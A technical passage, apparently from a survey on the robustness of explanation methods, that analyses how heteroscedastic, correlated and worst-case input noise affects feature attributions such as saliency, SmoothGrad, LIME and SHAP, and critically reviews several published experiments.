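When several features are noisy, the variance of an attribution also depends on how the noise is spread over them. The total size of the noise is the sum of its variances across the features, which equals the expected squared length of the perturbation. To first order, an attribution has variance $g^\top\Sigma g$, where $g$ is the vector of its sensitivities to the features (a row of the Jacobian) and $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance matrix. For a given total size, this variance can be anything from zero to the total times $\lVert g\rVert^2$.

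### Unequal variances

For a shipment of 10 tonnes over 100 kilometres, gradient times input in the freight model has a sensitivity of 10 to distance and 1 to weight. If the errors in distance and weight are independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the variance of the attribution is $100\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$. Suppose the two input variances add up to 2, in a unit small enough for the first-order formula to hold. An even split gives an attribution variance of 101. Putting 1.9 on distance and 0.1 on weight raises it to 190.1, and the reverse split lowers it to 11.9.

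A tester who replaces $d$ unequal variances with their average $\bar\sigma^2$ makes an error of

$$\sum_j g_j^2\sigma_j^2-\bar\sigma^2\sum_j g_j^2 = d\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g_j^2,\sigma_j^2\big),$$

where the covariance is taken over the features. The average is therefore good enough if the noisier features are not systematically the ones that matter more, or less, to the score.

### Variance that depends on the signal

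Photon noise has a variance $\alpha x$ that grows with brightness $x$, and a camera's electronics add a constant variance $\beta$. The total is

$$\sigma^2(x)=\alpha x+\beta.$$

If $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.0001$, for example, and pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel has an error variance of 0.0001, a mid-grey pixel 0.0051 and a white pixel 0.0101. A tester who uses the mid-grey variance everywhere applies a variance 51 times too large to black pixels and about half the correct size to white ones.

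The effect on an attribution depends on the explainer. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, give the Jacobian of Integrated Gradients for a black baseline. The sensitivity of pixel $i$'s score to any other pixel contains the factor $x_i$, so it is zero when pixel $i$ is black. To first order, a black pixel's score therefore responds only to that pixel's own noise, and using the single $\sigma$ overstates the score's variance by the full factor of 51. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are known, the tester can easily correct this by drawing each pixel's noise with its own variance.

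### Noise in the target

Heteroscedastic noise can also affect the quantity that a model is trained to predict. Freight quotes for mountain roads might vary more than quotes for motorways, even when the distance and weight are known exactly. Because the quote isn't an input, this noise can change the model's attributions only by changing what the model learns during training.

A model can learn to predict the size of this noise, and an explainer can then attribute the predicted size to the input features. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give a regression network two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s$, and train it to minimise

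$$\log s+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{s}.$$

If the expected squared error at some input is $v$, the expected loss there is $\log s+v/s$, which is smallest at $s=v$. The second output therefore learns to estimate the expected squared error. Training on this loss from the start can be unstable, so training begins with squared error alone. Ordinary explainers such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are then applied to the variance output.

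Iversen and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 75 features, of which 70 determined the mean of the target and the other five determined only its noise. SHAP on the variance output ranked all five noise features highest when averaged over the test inputs, while SHAP on the mean output missed them. SHAP did less well on single predictions, recovering 70% of the noise features on average when the noise pattern was complicated. The clean separation between the two groups of features makes scoring easy, but they expect the groups to overlap in real data.

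An explanation of the variance output shows which features make the target unpredictable. Finding out how much that explanation would change if the features themselves were measured badly requires a separate test with input noise.

### Correlated errors

For two features whose errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of a score is

$$g_1^2\sigma_1^2+g_2^2\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,g_1g_2\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

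If both sensitivities and both variances are 1, this is 2 for independent errors, 3.8 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.2 for a correlation of −0.9. If one sensitivity is −1 instead, the last two values swap.

Even a weak correlation matters when many features share it. If all errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the score is

$$\sigma^2\Big[(1-\rho)\sum_j g_j^2+\rho\Big(\sum_j g_j\Big)^2\Big].$$

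If a score has sensitivity 1 to each of 100 features, and the error in each feature has variance 1, independent errors give the score a variance of 100. A correlation of 0.1 between every pair of errors raises that variance to 1,090. If half of the sensitivities are −1, as they might be for a score that depends on the contrast between neighbouring pixels, the same correlation gives a variance of 90, because the shared part of the error cancels. A test with independent noise gives both scores a variance of 100, so it can't distinguish an explainer that adds up a sensor's drift from one that cancels it.

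Noise can be both correlated and signal-dependent, as in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise* (Azzari, Borges and Foi, 2018). The noise covariance matrix is then $\Sigma=DRD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the noise standard deviations for each feature and $R$ is the noise correlation matrix.

The scores can also be correlated, which affects their ranking. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. If noise leaves this total unchanged, one score can rise only when others fall. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that for $m$ such scores with equal variance $\sigma^2$, each pair has covariance $-\sigma^2/(m-1)$. The difference between two scores then has variance $2\sigma^2 m/(m-1)$, compared with $2\sigma^2$ if the scores were independent. This variance doubles with two features and rises by 11% with ten.

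The proof assumes that every pair has the same covariance, which doesn't follow from equal variances once there are four or more features. Most noise also changes the prediction, and therefore the total. Still, the MUE would not reflect any such effect, because it uses only the diagonal of the attribution's covariance matrix.

### Random and worst-case directions

An adversary can be thought of as noise that puts its whole budget into one direction. To see how much this gains, compare it with a perturbation $\delta$ of the same length $\varepsilon$ whose direction is random, with all directions equally likely. By symmetry, no feature gets more of the squared length than any other and no two are correlated, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]=(\varepsilon^2/d)\,I$. The mean squared change in the attribution is then

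$$\mathbb{E}\lVert J\delta\rVert^2=\mathrm{Tr}\big(J\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]J^\top\big)=\frac{\varepsilon^2\lVert J\rVert_F^2}{d},$$

where $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. The root-mean-square change is $\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_F/\sqrt d$.

The adversary chooses the direction that $J$ stretches most. Wang and Kong prove that, if the attribution is linear within the budget, its largest possible change is $\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_2$, where $\lVert J\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value of $J$. The perturbations that achieve it are $\varepsilon v$ and $-\varepsilon v$, where $v$ is the corresponding singular vector. Dividing the maximum by the root-mean-square change gives

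$$\frac{\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_2}{\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_F/\sqrt d}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{r}},\qquad r=\frac{\lVert J\rVert_F^2}{\lVert J\rVert_2^2}.$$

The quantity $r$ is the stable rank of $J$. Since $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ is also the sum of the squared singular values, $r$ is 1 if the attribution responds to a single direction and $d$ if it responds equally to all of them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ values, which gives these ratios:

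| Stable rank | Worst case relative to a random perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 150,528 | 1 |

Two explainers of the same prediction can have different ratios. For 3 tonnes over 200 kilometres in the freight model, both rows of $J$ for gradient times input are (3, 2). The stable rank is 1, and the worst perturbation changes the scores $\sqrt2$ times as much as a random one. The saliency scores are the weight and the distance, so a perturbation in any direction changes them by its own length. Their stable rank is 2, and the ratio is 1.

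Random and worst-case tests can therefore rank explainers in opposite orders. Suppose that, on the 224-pixel image, explainer A's Jacobian has a single non-zero singular value of 10, while explainer B's is the identity matrix (as for gradient times input in a linear model whose weights are all 1). A random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes A's attribution by $0.026\varepsilon$ and B's by $\varepsilon$, so A looks 39 times more stable. A worst-case perturbation of the same length changes A's attribution by $10\varepsilon$ and B's by $\varepsilon$, so B looks 10 times more stable.

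Robustness studies use both worst-case and average measures. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, describe the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest ratio of attribution change to input change in a neighbourhood, and average sensitivity, which is the mean of that ratio. For a linear attribution with random directions, the largest ratio equals $\lVert J\rVert_2$ and the mean is at most $\lVert J\rVert_F/\sqrt d$. They also use the stable rank of the neural network itself as a heuristic for how robust its explanations are.

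The trace that Chiaburu and colleagues compute isn't enough to determine $r$ for real explainers, because it gives $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ but not $\lVert J\rVert_2$. Wang and Kong published heat maps of the Jacobian of Integrated Gradients on three image datasets, and the diagonal dominates in all of them. If the Jacobian were exactly diagonal, $r$ would be the sum of the squared diagonal entries divided by the largest of those squares. If 1,000 diagonal entries were similar in size and the rest were near zero, the ratio for the 224-pixel image would be 12 rather than 388.

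The theoretical argument for the diagonal pattern is less convincing than the heat maps. It relies on second derivatives vanishing as a smooth network approaches a ReLU network, but they vanish only between kinks. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path that can cross kinks, and a crossing can contribute a finite amount to the off-diagonal entries however sharp the kink is.

### The same geometry in classification

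The evidence for the $\sqrt d$ factor is better in classification, where researchers have measured how much noise it takes to change a decision. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. This ratio is below $\sqrt{2500}=50$ because the paper measures the noise size at which 1% of random perturbations change the decision, and the best-aligned 1% can be shorter than a typical perturbation and still change it.

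Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also studied an adversary who can search only a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The shortest perturbation that changes the decision is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full space. They tested this on four image networks, with 1,000 images each and subspaces as small as 1% of the input dimensions. The measured lengths averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

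The subspace result also applies to an attribution with $r=1$. An adversary confined to a random 1% of the dimensions of the 224-pixel image can achieve about a tenth of the largest possible change, or 39 times the change from a random perturbation. Noise that is only partly adversarial can therefore do much more damage than a Gaussian test would suggest.

### Where the linear calculation fails

The ratio $\sqrt{d/r}$ is undefined for the saliency of a ReLU network because $J$ is zero between kinks, so Wang and Kong replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation. In the original network, an adversary tries to reach a kink. A kink is locally a flat boundary, so the geometry of Fawzi and colleagues applies to it. If the nearest kink is a distance $t$ away, the adversary needs a perturbation of length $t$. A random perturbation of length $100t$ crosses that kink only about once in 19,000 draws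 if the image has 150,528 values and the boundary stays flat over that distance. The random perturbation might cross many other kinks in a large network, but these may not be the ones where the saliency jumps most.

For large $\varepsilon$, the attribution can be nonlinear within the budget, and the true maximum can be above or below $\varepsilon\lVert J\rVert_2$. Wang and Kong checked their bound with a standard attack on networks trained to be robust. Between 0% and 6.2% of the attacked inputs exceeded the linear bound, depending on the network and dataset. They also report that the linear approximation for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 had an error of 0.07 to 0.09, which they call negligible compared with the average attribution's length of 3.47. It is more relevant to compare the error with the change in the attribution, which averaged 0.20 to 0.41 under their attacks with a budget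 of 0.1 per pixel value. The linear error may therefore be a substantial part of the change.

The ratio of worst-case to random change depends on the norm used to limit the perturbation. Suppose every feature can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation for a single score moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, for a total change of $\varepsilon\sum_j|g_j|$. Choosing the signs at random gives a root-mean-square change of $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. The ratio is 1 if only one feature matters and $\sqrt d$ if all sensitivities have the same magnitude. Finding the exact maximum change in the whole attribution vector, measured by the length of the change, is NP-hard. Wang and Kong's simplest upper bound is $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\lVert J\rVert_2$, which can be very loose for images.

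Clipping to the valid range also restricts the adversary, since a black pixel can only get brighter and a white one only darker. If every pixel is at one of these limits and the signs of $v$ are unrelated to which limit each pixel is at, the best permitted perturbation achieves about 71% of the linear maximum when $r=1$.

Many attacks must also keep the prediction unchanged, but this constraint may not reduce the maximum. The perturbations $\varepsilon v$ and $-\varepsilon v$ change the attribution by the same amount, and a linear boundary with one rival class can exclude at most one of them. Wang and Kong use this argument only for the runner-up class. With several rival classes, both perturbations could be excluded.

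### Why random sampling misses the worst direction

In high dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. The component of a random unit vector along $v$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.26% for the 224-pixel image. Taking the maximum over many draws gets only slightly closer to the worst case. When $r=1$, the largest change among 100 random perturbations is typically about 0.7% of the worst case, and among a million it is about 1.3%.

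Iversen and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants as the maximum over 100 random perturbations of each input. Their data have far fewer dimensions, so the problem is milder. If the features have similar scales and $r=1$, the largest value from 100 draws is about 30% of the true maximum with 75 features and about 70% with 11. These estimates are still useful for comparing explainers with similar stable ranks, but they are lower bounds on the worst case.

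A tester can find $v$ much faster by power iteration, at least where the attribution is smooth. The method starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $J$ and then by $J^\top$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along every singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the component along $v$, which has the largest, comes to dominate. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing $J$, which would have 22.7 billion entries for a saliency map with one score per value of the 224-pixel image. A random-noise test with small $\sigma$ already gives an estimate of $\lVert J\rVert_F$, so adding power iteration is enough to estimate the stable rank.

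## Explanation methods that average over noise

Some explanation methods themselves add noise to the input and average the results. The noise distribution is then part of the explanation's definition. The same method computes different scores with Gaussian noise than with Laplace noise, and taking more samples won't remove the difference. Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that define an attribution, and ask authors to report it.

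### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

SmoothGrad averages saliency over noisy copies of the input. In the carrier's tariff, the saliency of weight jumps from 2 to 5 at 10 tonnes, so SmoothGrad gives $2+3p$, where $p$ is the probability that the noisy weight exceeds 10 tonnes. For a shipment one standard deviation of the noise below 10 tonnes, noise distributions with the same variance give different scores: 2.48 for Gaussian, 2.27 for Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) and 2.63 for uniform.

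These scores have an exact meaning. Let $F(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(x+\delta)]$ be the noise-smoothed model, whose prediction at $x$ is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$. If the distribution of $\delta$ doesn't depend on $x$, then

$$\nabla F(x)=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\delta)],$$

because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. With unlimited draws, SmoothGrad is therefore the ordinary saliency of $F$ (the same smoothed model that some robustness certificates use). This holds for any noise density, and for ReLU networks too, since a random draw almost never lands exactly on a kink. It fails for models that jump, such as decision trees. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad is zero even where $F$ has a slope.

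Smoothing also removes the jump from the explanation. As the weight increases, SmoothGrad for the tariff rises from 2 to 5, following the cumulative distribution of the noise. Its steepest slope is 3 times the peak of the noise density. With a standard deviation of 0.1 tonnes, that slope is 12 per tonne for Gaussian noise, 21 for Laplace and 8.7 for uniform, so uniform noise gives the most stable score of the three at the kink. First-order propagation works again for errors much smaller than 0.1 tonnes.

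Heatmaps often show only the size of each score. Taking the absolute value after averaging discards the sign of $\nabla F$, but taking it before averaging gives $\mathbb{E}|\nabla f(x+\delta)|$, which isn't the gradient of $F$. For example, with symmetric noise around $v=0$, the slope of $f(v)=|v|$ is −1 as often as it is 1. The signed slopes average to 0, which is the correct gradient because $F$ has its minimum at $v=0$, but their absolute values average to 1.

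Seo and colleagues expand SmoothGrad as the clean saliency plus a series of higher derivatives, and conclude that it doesn't smooth the gradient because the series has no smoothing term. That conclusion doesn't follow, since the series is simply Gaussian smoothing written out term by term. Suppose the saliency contains a ripple $\cos(kx)$. Their series then gives

$$\cos(kx)\Big(1-\frac{k^2\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{k^4\sigma^4}{8}-\dots\Big)=e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}\cos(kx),$$

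so the noise shrinks the ripple, and it shrinks fast ripples most. The factor depends on the noise. For a ripple with a wavelength of about two standard deviations ($k\sigma=3$), Gaussian noise leaves 1% of the height and Laplace noise leaves 18%. Uniform noise leaves 17% with the sign reversed, so peaks in the saliency become troughs in the explanation.

VarGrad scores each feature by the variance of its noisy saliencies, so it gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero, even one that decides the prediction. The noise's tails and the model's kinks therefore affect the scores directly and can change how the features rank. Suppose a model adds the effects of two features. Feature A's slope jumps by 1 at a kink one standard deviation away, and feature B's slope jumps by 4 at a kink three standard deviations away. VarGrad gives A 0.134 and B 0.022 under Gaussian noise, but A 0.083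 and B 0.110 under Student-t noise with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance.

### Gradients from predictions alone

SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, but a tester who can only query predictions can still estimate $\nabla F$. Write the smoothed model as $F(x)=\int f(y)\,p(y-x)\,dy$, where $p$ is the noise density, and differentiate $p$ instead of $f$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\delta)]=\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla\log p(\delta)\,f(x+\delta)\big].$$

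The density must be continuous, and $f$ must grow slowly enough that the averages exist. For a decision tree, the left-hand side is zero, but the right-hand side still equals $\nabla F$.

Each prediction is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the noise. The numbers below are for unit-variance noise, and the Student-t row uses $\nu=3$ degrees of freedom and scale $s=1/\sqrt3$.

| Noise | Weight | At δ = 1 | At δ = 3 | At δ = 10 |
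|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\delta/\sigma^2$ | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Laplace | $\sqrt2\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta)/\sigma$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Student-t | $(\nu+1)\delta/(\nu s^2+\delta^2)$ | 2 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

Uniform noise between $-a$ and $a$ has a flat density, so its weight is zero everywhere except at the two ends, where the density drops. The identity becomes

$$F'(x)=\frac{f(x+a)-f(x-a)}{2a}.$$

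Under uniform noise, a feature's score depends only on the model's predictions at the two ends of that feature's noise range. With several features, the formula averages these predictions over the noise on the other features. The score can therefore have the opposite sign to the local slope of a ripple in the predictions.

The Gaussian weight has no upper limit, so an extreme draw can dominate the estimate. The Laplace weight has a constant size and the Student-t weight shrinks towards zero for large $|\delta|$, so both limit the influence of any single draw when the output is a probability. If the output grows in proportion to $\delta$, a draw's contribution grows with $\delta^2$ under the Gaussian weight and with $|\delta|$ under the Laplace weight, but levels off under the Student-t weight. The Student-t weight is bounded even for Cauchy noise, so the method still works for a classifier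 when the noise has infinite variance.

Bounded weights have higher variance than Gaussian weights. Where the model's output is a constant $c$, the true gradient is zero, but each draw still contributes $c$ times its weight. This contribution has variance $c^2/\sigma^2$ for Gaussian noise and $2c^2/\sigma^2$ for Laplace and Student-t noise. Subtracting $f(x)$ from every prediction removes this error without changing the mean, because the weights average to zero. Changes in the prediction caused by noise in other features remain. When there are many such features, Gaussian noise needs about half as many draws as Laplace or Student-t noise for the same accuracy.

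### Local regression

A LIME-style explainer fits a linear model to the predictions at the noisy copies. If the noise is independent with mean zero and equal variances, and the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, the coefficient of feature $i$ approaches

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_i f(x+\delta)]}{\sigma^2}.$$

The regression therefore uses the weight $\delta/\sigma^2$ for any noise distribution. It agrees with SmoothGrad for every model only if $-\frac{d}{d\delta}\log p(\delta)=\delta/\sigma^2$, which holds only when the noise is Gaussian.

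The function $f(\delta)=\delta^3$ shows how much the mean gradient and the regression slope can differ. Its gradient is $3\delta^2$, so the mean gradient is $3\sigma^2$ under any noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[\delta^4]/\sigma^2$, which is the kurtosis times $\sigma^2$. The slope therefore equals the mean gradient for Gaussian noise, at $3\sigma^2$, but is $6\sigma^2$ for Laplace noise and $1.8\sigma^2$ for uniform noise.

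The regression slope is a weighted average of gradients. Under Laplace noise, the gradient at a point $\delta$ has weight $(1+\sqrt2|\delta|/\sigma)/2$, so a gradient at the centre counts half as much as in SmoothGrad and distant gradients count more. Under uniform noise, the weight is $1.5(1-\delta^2/a^2)$, which is largest at the centre and zero at $\pm a$. A local regression therefore describes a wider neighbourhood than SmoothGrad under the same Laplace noise, and a narrower one under the same uniform noise.

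*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) proves the agreement for Gaussian noise and, to fix LIME's instability on images, introduces a version of LIME in which the user chooses the sampling distribution. LIME switches superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) on or off with equal probability, then weights each sample by $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$, where $m$ is the number switched off. At the default $\sigma=0.25$ with 20 superpixels, a sample with one superpixel off has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and one with ten off about $10^{-70}$. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have at most one off, so the regression's penalty on large coefficients outweighs the data and pushes the scores towards zero.

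GLIME-Binomial draws samples directly from the weighted distribution, and with enough samples it gives the same scores as LIME. The Gaussian, Laplace and uniform variants add noise to the image instead. Tan and colleagues measured stability on ImageNet photographs by running each explainer with ten random seeds and comparing the 20 highest-scoring features. Their measure was the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. LIME scored about 0.4 at its default setting even with more than 2,000 samples. The figures for two of the variants with 1,024 samples were:

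| σ | GLIME-Binomial | GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The 0.998 figure is suspect. According to the sampling formula, GLIME-Binomial at $\sigma=0.25$ switches off each superpixel about once in 9 million draws. If the experiment followed the formula and an image had 40 superpixels, more than 99% of runs would have used only copies of the original image, and a regression on identical images can't separate the effects of different superpixels. The Gaussian variant's figures hardly change over a twentyfold range of $\sigma$, so agreement between seeds doesn't help a user choose $\sigma$.

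The theoretical basis for the claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME is also weak. The claim relies on comparing upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs, but LIME may need fewer samples than its upper bound. The measurements are better evidence, since the binomial and Gaussian variants were stable after 200 to 400 samples.

Tan and colleagues compared noise distributions of equal variance by measuring the local fidelity of the resulting explanations, defined as $1/(1+\text{MSE})$. The MSE is the mean squared difference between the model and the linear explanation at points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the image. Laplace noise usually gave the highest fidelity, though Gaussian noise sometimes did better at larger distances. Fidelity tended to peak at an $\epsilon$ larger than $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise on each feature. This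 is expected, because such noise on $d$ features has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$.

### Choosing the amount of noise

To test how much SmoothGrad depends on $\sigma$, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared maps made with $\sigma=0.2$ to maps made with 0.1 and 0.3 for 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The maps differed greatly for ordinary networks and less for adversarially trained ones. For GoogLeNet, adversarial training raised the average Spearman correlation between the maps by a factor of 2.5. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the ordinary GoogLeNet's average was at most 0.4.

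Some of that disagreement may be sampling error, because each map averaged only 50 noisy copies. In a separate test at $\sigma=0.15$, Bansal and colleagues compared maps averaged over 50 and 800 copies. The pixel-by-pixel difference was more than five times as large for an ordinary ResNet-50 as for its adversarially trained version.

Bansal and colleagues also found that, as the number of copies grew, the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map became more similar to the plain gradient of the adversarially trained network, with SSIM rising by a factor of up to 1.4. They warn, fairly, that this could mislead users, since the two networks are different. The similarity may arise because more copies bring the map closer to the gradient of the smoothed model $F$, which is smoother than $f$, and adversarial training also tends to produce smoother gradients. SmoothGrad is therefore a poor choice for finding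 the slope of $f$ at $x$ itself.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* why $\sigma$ has both a lower and an upper limit. The gradient of a deep network fluctuates sharply from one linear piece to the next, so the noisy copies must cover many pieces for the fluctuations to average out. But if the copies are too far from the input, a linear approximation around them no longer describes the input.

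SmoothTaylor, Goh and colleagues' own explainer, multiplies the gradient at each noisy copy $z$ by the displacement back to the input and averages $(x_i-z_i)\,\partial f(z)/\partial x_i$. The resulting score measures curvature. For Gaussian noise, the identity for $\nabla F$ shows that it equals $-\sigma^2$ times the average second derivative. In a linear model the gradient is constant and the displacement averages to zero, so every feature's score approaches zero. The same happens in the freight model, where the gradient for distance depends only on the noise in the weight. Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 draws. With so few, a linear model's map would consist entirely of sampling error, but it could still look sensible because the typical size of the error would be proportional to each feature's gradient.

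They also propose tuning $\sigma$ separately for each image, to make the map either smoother or better at finding the pixels that matter to the prediction. If $\sigma$ depends on the input, however, the mean gradient is no longer the gradient of the smoothed model. Write the noise as $\sigma(x)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has mean 0, variance 1 and a fixed distribution. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma(x)\varepsilon)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x+\sigma(x)\varepsilon)\,(1+\sigma'(x)\varepsilon)\big].$$

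SmoothGrad omits the term with $\sigma'(x)$. For Gaussian noise, that term equals $\sigma(x)\sigma'(x)$ times the average second derivative, so the omission matters in regions where the model is curved.

For $f(v)=v^2$ and speckle noise whose standard deviation is half the pixel value $x$, the smoothed model is $1.25x^2$ and its gradient is $2.5x$. SmoothGrad gives $2x$, which is 20% too low. If the noise variance is instead $\alpha x+\beta$, as in a camera, the smoothed model's gradient is $2x+\alpha$, but SmoothGrad still gives $2x$. The missing term comes from the change in $\sigma$ with the input. When software picks $\sigma$ by trying several values for each image, this term may not exist, because the chosen $\sigma$ can jump between neighbouring images.

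Noise can also push pixels out of their valid range, to values absent from the network's training images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and Gaussian noise has $\sigma=0.15$, a mid-grey pixel leaves the range in 0.09% of draws, a pixel at 0.9 in 25% and a white pixel in half.

Clipping the noisy pixels keeps them in the valid range but changes the smoothed model. Only the draws in which a pixel stays inside the range contribute to the model's derivative with respect to that pixel, since a small change in $x$ doesn't change a clipped pixel. In a linear model, a white pixel therefore gets half the score of a mid-grey pixel with the same coefficient. Computing the gradient at the clipped image and ignoring the clipping step gives the two pixels equal scores, but those scores are not the gradient of the smoothed model.

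Another remedy is to reduce the noise near the limits, for instance by setting each pixel's $\sigma$ to a third of its distance from the nearer limit. Each pixel then leaves the range in at most 0.27% of draws. But fully black or fully white pixels get no noise, and the term with $\sigma'(x)$ comes back because $\sigma$ depends on the pixel's value.

### Medians instead of means

Taking the median of the gradients also limits the influence of extreme values. For the tariff, the median saliency is 2 for any shipment below 10 tonnes under any symmetric noise, so the score does not depend on the noise's tails. However, the median also removes the smoothing, because it jumps from 2 to 5 at 10 tonnes, as the clean saliency does.

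A confidence interval for a median is easy to compute without knowing the noise distribution. If a score varies continuously, each independent draw has an even chance of exceeding the true median, so the number of draws above it is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 50 draws, the interval from the 18th to the 33rd value in sorted order contains the true median with 97% probability. However, this interval is for the median gradient, which isn't generally the gradient of $F$.

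SHAP averages over reference values for the absent features, so outliers can affect it too. In *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022) propose median-SHAP, which replaces this mean with a median. For each set of known features, it takes the median prediction over the reference values, then combines the changes in these medians using the usual SHAP weights. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the median prediction. The method suits survival times, which tend to be skewed because some patients live much longer than most.

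One of their examples is a model with a single feature $x$, uniform between 0 and 1, that normally returns $-x$ but returns $-x-1000$ when $x$ exceeds 0.99. The mean prediction is −10.5 and the median is −0.5. At $x=0.3$ the prediction is −0.3, so the SHAP score is 10.2 and the median-SHAP score is 0.2, a difference that comes entirely from the top 1% of reference values.

Ter-Minassian and colleagues tested median-SHAP on 500 heart-attack patients and 198 breast-cancer patients. They trained a second model to classify whether the predicted survival time was above the median, explained it with ordinary SHAP, and compared its scores with those that SHAP and median-SHAP gave for the original model. For age in the heart data, the average difference was 7.84 with SHAP and 1.87 with median-SHAP. Median-SHAP was closer for six of the eight features they report and further away for two. The test's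 design favours median-SHAP because the second model's task is defined by the median. The experiment also didn't measure how the scores change when the patients' data are noisy.

### Are the model's answers reliable on noisy inputs?

Averaging over noise assumes that the model's predictions at the noisy inputs are meaningful. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) argue in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that they often aren't. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. They measured calibration after replacing features with zeros or average values, or blurring parts of images, and found large calibration errors in most of the networks they tested.

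Their remedy, ReCalX, divides the network's raw class scores by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the network less confident. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one $T$ to clean data, whereas ReCalX groups inputs by the share of features perturbed and fits a separate $T$ to each group. For a vision transformer with perturbed features replaced by zeros, ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.008, while ordinary temperature scaling increased it to 0.306.

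The recalibrated explanations were also more stable under small changes to the input. In the same setting, LIME's average sensitivity fell from 1.50 to 1.16 and KernelSHAP's from 1.40 to 1.28. But the maximum sensitivity of feature ablation barely changed for DenseNet121, a convolutional network, falling from 0.777 to 0.776. Decker and colleagues also tested whether the highest-scoring features mattered to the task. On a table of electricity data, removing the three features ranked highest by ReCalX and retraining raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three ranked highest by the original explanations.

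Their theory is less persuasive for single predictions. They bound the mean squared difference per feature between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model. The bound is twice the largest calibration error plus $\sqrt{8\log(1/q)}$, where $q$ is the chance that the bound fails. At $q=0.05$ the second term is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the squared difference cannot exceed 4, and the bound holds however bad the calibration is.

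The experiments replaced or blurred features, so they don't show how well calibrated the same networks are under additive noise. A version for SmoothGrad would need a temperature for each noise level. Dividing the raw class scores by one temperature only rescales the map, but if the explainer uses probabilities, the temperature changes each draw's gradient by a different factor and can reorder the features. In both cases the explanation describes the recalibrated model, so an auditor who wants to know how an overconfident model behaves on noisy inputs should explain the original.

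## Experiments with injected random noise

Under first-order propagation, reducing the noise's standard deviation to a tenth should reduce the attribution variance to a hundredth. Chiaburu and colleagues tested this prediction on five explainers. It held for some, but others had no variance, or a variance that didn't shrink with the noise.

### Noise in the inputs

Chiaburu and colleagues used two small ReLU networks. One takes the nine features of Auto MPG, and the other classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The explainers were saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Guided Backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients at each ReLU. The researchers added independent Gaussian noise to every input value, with σ from 0.000001 to 0.5. At each σ, they compared the measured MUE with the MUE predicted from the Jacobian,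 averaging both over ten randomly chosen inputs.

Because the MUE divides by the number of scores, its values for the two datasets aren't comparable. If the total variance equals the squared length of the clean attribution, the MUE is 0.11 for a car with 9 scores but 0.0013 for a digit with 784. A single input whose clean attribution is close to zero can also dominate the average over ten inputs.

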